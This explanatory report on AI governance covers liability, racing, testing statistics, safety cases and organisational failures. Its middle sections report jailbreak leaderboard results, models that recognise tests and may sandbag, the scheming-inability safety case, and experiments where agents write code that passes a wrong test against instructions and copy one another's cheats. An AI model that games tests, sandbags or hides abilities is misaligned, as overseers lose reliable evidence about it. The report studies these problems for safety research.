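Most of the experts interviewed were more worried about weak AI rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep small companies out. Only three of the interviews touched on using policy against competitors, although a popular theory holds that large AI companies want strict rules for that purpose. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy at the time.

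Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, have since taken a more pessimistic view. They listed 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Under the stricter definition, making that argument is only persuasion unless it changes a policy for the worse, so the count is better evidence of attempted capture than of actual capture.

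Groups other than AI companies also have something to gain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, any of whom might press a central regulator for protection.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, think that governments have responded to their ignorance by handing the details to private standards bodies, and they are critical of the result. The main international standard for managing AI calls for a business to adopt objectives such as fairness and to assess its impacts, but leaves the business to work out what this means in practice. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen such standards, on condition that they did not share them. Engineers may be the right people to decide how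 to build a steamboat boiler, since everyone agrees that it should not explode. But how much discrimination or danger to accept from an AI system is a political question, and they want elected governments to answer it.

Under one proposal, governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, inspect systems and impose fines. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on leniency, because a regulator whose clients missed the government's targets would lose its licence. For biological weapons, a panel of experts would license testing firms whose methods justify high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make certain toxins. The hope is that investors would then fund oversight methods, as they already fund AI.

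Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would cover, but he and Hadfield openly discuss how it could fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, private agencies rated the safety of investments badly, with no formal government oversight. American aviation officials left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing and did not have the money to check its work properly. The market for regulating frontier AI would also be tiny. With ten developers and five regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, so annoying one may lose it half its income.

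How the government pays private regulators also matters. Bova and colleagues show that a bounty for each unsafe company caught can discourage regulators from investing in good tests. In their model, companies see how closely a regulator is looking before they decide how careful to be. A regulator with excellent tests would therefore deter unsafe behaviour, catch nobody and earn nothing. Bova and colleagues propose paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. But then the government needs enough experts of its own to notice what the regulators missed, and the shortage of such experts was a large part of the case for private regulators.

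Outcome targets also suit common harms better than rare ones. A government can compare firms that test self-driving cars by counting their clients' crashes, but it can't wait for several engineered pandemics to identify a careless testing firm.

### A firm that cannot pay

The 2025 framework for private governance would encourage companies to join a similar scheme by protecting them from lawsuits. The strength of that incentive depends on how much companies already fear lawsuits.

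Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, and leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the product. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984, Shavell compared this with direct regulation on four points:

- whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm
- whether anyone would actually sue
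- how much each system costs to run

Frontier AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on liability. But the possible harm is large and hard to trace to one model, and both of these are reasons to rely on regulation.

Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and a precaution would cut the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion). It is worth only $100 million to the developer (0.1% of $100 billion), because the developer cannot lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $500 million, society should want it, but the developer will not buy it. If victims have only an even chance of suing successfully, the precaution's value to the developer falls to $50 million. The cap on its losses also means the developer has no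 financial reason to be more careful about a $1 trillion disaster than about a $100 billion one.

Insurance would help a little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover, wholly or mostly. If a law required that much cover and insurers priced the risk perfectly, the precaution would be worth $120 million to the firm and its insurer together, so they still would not pay $500 million for it.

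The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which may make an executive want to avoid a disaster even if the company could survive it financially. It also assumes that everyone knows what the precaution achieves. In an extension of Shavell's model, firms that underestimate their risk take even less care.

A rule that requires the precaution avoids the problem of firms having too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, provided that the regulator knows the precaution exists. For this reason Shavell usually favours combining rules with liability. The rule sets a minimum level of precaution, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if a firm's assets are small enough compared with the harm, the threat will not lead it to do more than the rule requires.

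The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability can do much more than this. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to three scholars who would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He agrees that ordinary damages fail when compensation is impossible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that when a firm causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, it should be charged for the catastrophe it risked.

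In the example above, suppose the developer's carelessness creates a 0.1% chance of the trillion-dollar disaster and a 1% chance of a $100 million accident. Ordinary liability leaves $900 billion of the disaster's damage uncovered, which is an expected loss of $900 million. A court could make up for this by adding $90 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, since 1% of $90 billion is also $900 million. The firm could barely afford this, but it would then face the full expected cost of its carelessness.

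If the smaller accident were only as likely as the disaster, the punitive damages would have to be $900 billion and the firm would again be bankrupt. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, with the company's experts opposing the victims'.

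The same post concedes that liability can't do much about racing. If a developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, the leaders may hurry and take less care, and no court would hold that developer responsible for the consequences.

### Why a close race is dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Each team gets a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

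A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by d, and their enmity is e. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − d. It gains from doing this whenever s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently when s is greater than d/e. The most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is therefore d/e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, this limit is 0.2, and the chance of disaster at that level is 80%. The limit rises to 0.5 if enmity falls to 0.2, or to 0.6 if enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead grows to 0.3.

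More teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third when there are two teams and one sixth when there are five. The race is also more dangerous when skill counts for little compared with cutting corners, since skill gaps then produce smaller leads.

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely in the model when teams know their own skill and each other's. If two completely hostile teams know neither, cutting safety a little improves a team's odds of winning only a little, and both settle at a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If they know both, the average lead is one third, so average safety is one third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. This is because teams that can see they are nearly level have a strong reason to undercut each other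 on safety. The result complicates the case for more disclosure by AI companies, though it applies only to disclosing how capable a team is, not to disclosing its precautions.

The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety always slows developers down, and that nobody can enforce an agreement, so these percentages are not forecasts.

Bova and colleagues' model adds a regulator. Skipping precautions lets a company finish sooner. Suppose this halves the time, which doubles the value of the prize, but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes the prize out. Ignoring the small cost of the precautions, two careful companies can each expect half a prize. A careless company racing a careful one can expect 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 of a prize, and the careful one gets nothing. Two careless companies can expect 0.4 each. Each company therefore does better by being careless, whatever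 its rival does, even though both would do better if both were careful. A regulator can reverse this incentive if it catches careless companies often enough and slows them down, so its success depends heavily on how well anyone can detect an unsafe system.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of its tasks, and testers run n trials without seeing a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of this clean run is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the largest value they accept satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this largest value is about 3/n.

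By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high. If a billion people each made one request a week, it would produce a thousand failures a week, which is tolerable if the failures are rude answers but not if they are working recipes for a pathogen. If testers find a failure and engineers retrain the model to remove it, the testers have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

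The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker keeps searching until he finds a request that works, rather than picking requests at random, so a low average failure rate is little protection against him.

A model that can recognise a test breaks the assumption more thoroughly. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, but never mistakes real use for a test. Testers will then see failures at a hundredth of the rate that users do, so their 3 million clean trials show that the failure rate in real use is below one in 10,000, not one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials show nothing about real use, however many there are. Researchers have measured some of this ability in existing models. Running more of the same tests won't help, but making them harder to tell from real use might.

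### Writing tests into law

Lawmakers who want a standard test usually choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. The EU's AI Act relies on them in several key provisions, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that such laws may be based on bad measurements. A benchmark can't distinguish between the best models once they all score near the top, and a high score means little if the questions were in the model's training data.

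Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that benchmark results don't generalize the way crash-test results do. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to do so at 60, because they understand the physics that connects the two. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next, even if the two questions look nearly identical.

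To demonstrate this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They wrote each one in 20 formats, changing the wording of the introduction, the punctuation or the capital letters but not the request itself. They gave them to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the format, and for one it varied by 20. One model listed methods of suicide in response to a request in one format and refused the same request in another.

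The experiment used fairly small models, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to frontier models. It also suggests that testing every request in many formats and reporting the worst score would partly fix the problem. Stanovsky and colleagues would rather stop using benchmarks as a basis for regulation. They want human oversight and audits of the system's behavior for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and only warnings to users for low-risk ones. This approach may suit a hospital, but it does little about a criminal who uses a general-purpose model at home.

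A law could still make good use of tests if it treated failures and passes differently. One clear failure proves that a model can do something dangerous, which is a sound reason to block its release. A pass is much weaker evidence, and a law that accepts it as proof of safety gives developers a reason to prefer easy tests.

### When one cause disables every safeguard

If a defence-in-depth system has three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But a single cause can also disable all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a chief executive desperate to beat a rival might shorten the tests, loosen the filters and move the monitoring staff to another project in the same week. If there is a 2% chance that management pressure disables all three layers, the total chance of failure rises to about 2.1% (2% plus 0.1%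 of the remaining 98%), 21 times the original figure.

Better engineering barely changes the total. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others would reduce it from 2.10% to 2.01%, and making each of the three layers ten times as reliable would still leave it just over 2%. Halving the chance that managers disable everything would reduce it to 1.1%.

This is the strongest formal reason to care about how AI companies are organised. It holds even if managers mean well and engineers are competent, however good the individual safeguards are. Once the safeguards are reasonably reliable, most of the remaining risk comes from what they have in common, including their management.

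But the 2% and the 10% are both assumptions. Nobody has measured how often managers at AI companies disable several safeguards at once, and the conclusion depends on that number. If it were 0.01% instead of 2%, the total would be 0.11%, and the company should spend its money on better filters. Management is also only one possible common cause. Three filters built on the same model may all miss the same trick, and the remedy is to have an engineer build one of them differently.

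Under this calculation, the remedy for bad management can also come from outside the company. Suppose an outside body can block a release, the managers cannot overrule it, and it misses 10% of the cases in which everything else has failed. The total drops from 2.1% to about 0.2%, even if the company's culture doesn't change. This works only while the outside body stays independent, because if the company captures it, the pressure that disables the other three layers disables it too.

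## What tests of AI systems show about technical measures

When a system passes every test, engineers can only estimate an upper limit on its failure rate, using the rule of three. For some software, they can also prove that a particular failure never happens.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

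The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can't try every input. An input of only eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer running a million tests a second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all. So the researchers turned the fuzz tests into exact statements about what the compiled code does on every input, which Claude then proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 places where the tests enter the code, and that they assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports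 that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed while working on them.

Nobody is going to read 180 million lines, but a small program called a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. Other programmers have verified the checker. People can therefore rely on the work of a model they don't trust, which is rarely possible with AI.

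Formal verification can prove a property only if someone states it exactly. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example "At most one of these traffic lights is green", but warns against hoping that such methods will solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all. "This model will not help anyone make a weapon" is not exact enough to prove, because whether an answer helps depends on who asked, what they already knew and what they do next. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the hard part is now deciding what to prove, and their firm does verification commercially. A program that provably never crashes can still send a customer's bank details to the wrong person. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but doesn't assume that a formally verified system is correct.

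Proofs might be more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself. A sandbox is ordinary software, and an engineer can write down a property it should have, such as "no message leaves except through this channel." The failures of isolation in 2026 make a proof of that property worth having. But the proof would cover the sandbox only as the engineer described it, and would not show what the model does with access that its developer grants on purpose.

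### Comparing safeguards

Nobody has a proof that a model will refuse dangerous requests, so testers attack the safeguards and count how often they fail. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report testing four leading models this way in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research organisation. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with experts' help. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

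| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The gap between the models is large. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided jailbreaks were universal. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three puts the universal share of random jailbreaks below about 0.3%. That limit applies only to the kinds of jailbreaks sampled. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a particular model, which can be more powerful.

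FAR.AI calls its pass mark a minimal standard. To meet it, a model has to resist attacks that are easy to find. Developers can achieve this with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Failing it does show that the safeguards are worse than they need to be.

The results show that good safeguards against common attacks exist, but that companies left to themselves don't all adopt them. Two of the four models had them. A criminal whom one model refuses can try another, so the public gets roughly the protection of the weakest capable model. Better filters at Anthropic don't solve that problem. A rule that applied to every developer might, and it would be easier to write than most because some developers already use the required defences. The comparison doesn't show why some companies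 lagged. Their managers may not have wanted to pay for the safeguards or accept more refusals of harmless requests, or they may have had other priorities.

Newer models are not always better protected. Expert-guided testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall in Grok 4.5. The same tests had found none in the previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These differences seem to reflect what each company chose to work on more than general technical progress.

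### When a model recognises a test

When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack such an ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given the model fewer tools than a customer would. The model may even have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already made some assessments unreliable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. Apollo could see the problem because the model wrote about it. A model that recognised the test but didn't mention it would have produced results that looked more reassuring.

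If a model can recognize when it is being tested, this probably skews tests of its inclinations more than tests of its abilities. A model has to underperform on purpose to hide an ability, whereas training alone might teach it to behave well whenever a situation resembles a test.

Researchers are trying to make tests more realistic and to watch for suspicious behaviour during tests. Nobody knows how reliably future models will be able to tell a well-designed test from real use.

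### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. This was a shrewd claim to choose because no one can yet prove that a model has good aims, and those aims matter much less if the model is too weak to scheme successfully.

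The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four months of combined working time looking for reasons to doubt the premises. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case naturally tend to look for evidence that supports it.

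DeepMind based much of the first premise on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled. The reviewers responded with two accidents. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both changes got through even though nobody was trying to hide them, so the reviewers infer that a deliberate one might not need much stealth.

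The strength of this reply depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind did not define in the safety case. The reviewers counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's accident meets this threshold, since estimates put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, but Knight Capital's does not. Elsewhere DeepMind has used the phrase for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", a standard that even CrowdStrike's day of crashed computers probably does not meet. The examples therefore weaken DeepMind's case much more if it meant to rule out billion-dollar accidents than if it meant only catastrophes.

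For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

The reviewers turned this doubt into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify deploying the model. DeepMind had observed the model's behaviour on particular tasks and claimed that it lacked an ability. To support that claim, DeepMind needed to show that the model was not sandbagging, that the tasks covered the ability well, and that the tested version resembled the one its staff would use. The reviewers found no proof that the model was not sandbagging. The situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped enough that their number overstated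 the evidence. DeepMind also had not made clear whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory.

No developer can currently prove that a system is not sandbagging, so this objection would defeat almost any claim, based on testing alone, that a system lacks a capability. The reviewers accept this and say that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect are not enough by themselves for a high-stakes deployment.

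Another counter-case disputes the comparison between AI systems and employees. AI systems work faster than people and in greater numbers, they can produce more than people can check, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The people checking them get tired of false alarms, come to trust the system, or run out of time. DeepMind did not describe its oversight in enough detail for the reviewers to judge how well it would handle these problems. It referred only to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome.

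The remaining counter-case is that DeepMind's case covered only the product. Regulators of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices do not accept tests of the finished product as sufficient, and also want evidence about how the company designs and checks its products. The reviewers think that no developer can justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm with evidence about the product alone, however good its capability evaluations are. Their review of a technical document led them to much the same view as the researchers who want organisational change.

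Some of this criticism may be unfair to DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They also praised it as unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, and blamed many of its gaps on the state of the field.

Even a perfect case would soon be out of date, because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that this one assumes the model lacks. One is situational awareness, which makes an assistant more useful. Reviews are slow compared with model development. The review of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in April 2026, and by July FAR.AI was testing Gemini 3.1 Pro.

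### One agent and many agents

A developer that tests one copy of a model may learn little about how several copies will behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code anyway and passed.

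Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

In the first round, when teams had no earlier submissions to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A manager might easily add a sentence like that. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not get it.

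Catching cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because about as many agents cheated in teams that had seen no cheats. Experiments that changed only how the cheat was labelled provide stronger evidence. When the record included an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

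Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was recorded as accepted.

Cheating can spread quickly through a group of agents without lasting long. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none cheated on the second problem. Cheating persisted more in a different experiment. When agents were given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

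About 80% of the agents in these experiments ran on one OpenAI model, all of them worked on the same kind of task, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Nobody yet knows how often a cheat would appear and spread in a real company's systems. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may be part of the reason, in which case developers can address the problem in the model itself. But an earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be rash to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

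An evaluator who tested the main model alone would have correctly reported that it cheated 7% of the time, but a customer running it in teams could have seen a rate of 94%. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that the team receives warnings before it receives the acceptance. The customer will often be the one to set up the team and make these decisions, long after the developer has finished testing.

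### What a safety case should contain

Safety cases are supposed to cover a whole system in the setting where people will use it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to British nuclear regulation in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator was meant to set the goal, and the company would have to argue that its design met it. This makes it less of a problem that regulators know less than companies and that detailed rules go out of date.

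Habli and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier models are too narrow. Most assess whether a model has a dangerous capability and include little about any particular use. A hospital that uses a chatbot to help with diagnoses needs to know what happens when the chatbot invents a symptom and a tired doctor believes it. The hospital can't learn this from a test of whether the model can assist a terrorist.

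Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, go further and argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases tend to come at the end and argue that the model is safe because the developer looked for problems and found none. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that a record of test flights without a crash would not be enough. They also object to a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for weak systems. They think a safe organisation matters even more when the system is more powerful.

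The engine comparison has the same weakness as the crash test comparison, since nobody has a theory of language models to match the physics that engineers rely on. Even a complete record of an AI developer's careful decisions would show only that the company had been careful. The developer can record that it removed biological texts from the training data, for example, but it still has to test the model to find out whether that worked.

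Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team told to argue that a model is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described a bad one.

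Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. A British review highlighted this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues also report that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible.

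Outside reviewers who try to find flaws in the argument are one protection against this, but they need to see it. Barrett and colleagues could examine DeepMind's case only because DeepMind had published it, and they worried that criticising it in public would discourage other companies from publishing theirs.

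## What disasters in other industries suggest about organisations

The industries that use safety cases have had serious accidents, and sociologists have studied why organisations full of competent people let them happen. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argue that AI companies now resemble NASA, the nuclear industry and Boeing in the years before their disasters. Their argument draws on an old dispute over whether good management can prevent such accidents.

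### Three theories of why organisations fail

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or understand at the time, and are so tightly coupled that a fault in one spreads to others before anyone can intervene. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains why Perrow thought reorganising would not help. These systems need central control to keep everyone's actions consistent, but their operators also need the freedom to decide quickly, and a large organisation can't fully have both.

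Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded by studying apparent exceptions, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid. They called these high-reliability organisations, because they run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the habits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues found in them. Staff study every near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. People with different training debate what an odd event means. Teams practise responding to surprises, and anyone can halt operations. A shared culture keeps everyone working towards the same aims, so managers can leave many decisions to the people on the spot.

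Both schools chose examples that favour their conclusions. Perrow started with an accident, while his opponents started with organisations that had not yet had one, and an aircraft carrier can avoid accidents through luck as well as good management. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may be reliable for years while its staff gradually find shortcuts around the written procedures. The shortcuts do no harm until an emergency requires everyone to act together, which the staff can no longer do.

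The schools still disagree about whether to add safeguards, because each safeguard makes a system more complex. Kroll and colleagues follow Nancy Leveson, who thinks an extra control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. She thinks removing a hazard is better, because it reduces both risk and complexity. An AI developer that adds a fourth monitor to an agent should therefore know what its staff will do when that monitor contradicts the other three.

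The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a third theory in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because nothing bad has followed so far. Vaughan attributed the disaster more to the organisation than to the technology, but her findings are also a problem for the high-reliability school, because NASA's safety standards slipped even as it followed elaborate review procedures. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly traded lives for money. A larger penalty might have deterred managers who were doing that, but it has much less effect on people who sincerely believe they are being safe.

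### *Challenger* and the burden of proof

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Since 1982, NASA had classed them as parts with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after engineers found that a main seal had failed, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior managers responsible for Challenger's launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

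On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature the shuttle had flown at. The forecast for the launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). By several accounts, a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't.

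Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its recommendation, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to show that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible because cold seals didn't always fail. Five of the six booster joints held even on the morning of the disaster.

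AI safety staff would be in the same position if they had to prove that a release will cause harm. A model that gives dangerous help to one attacker in a thousand will look harmless in most demonstrations. If the developer instead had to prove that the model is safe, uncertainty about such rare cases would be a reason to wait.

The commission thought NASA would probably not have launched if the people making the decision had known all the facts, which makes the disaster look like a failure of communication. Vaughan focuses more on the people who did know about the damaged seals and had come to believe that the shuttle could safely fly with them. Better reporting would help with the first problem but less with the second, because the reports would go to people who had learned not to worry about the damage.

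### Three Mile Island and the warnings that went nowhere

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also feared from another reading that the system was too full, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that if they had left the water running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

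People elsewhere already knew about this danger. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. This did not lead to a serious accident because the plant was running at 9% power and the leak lasted only about 20 minutes. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, identified the problem more than a year before the accident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the commission found that his warning "fell between the cracks". These valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and the company had not told its customers.

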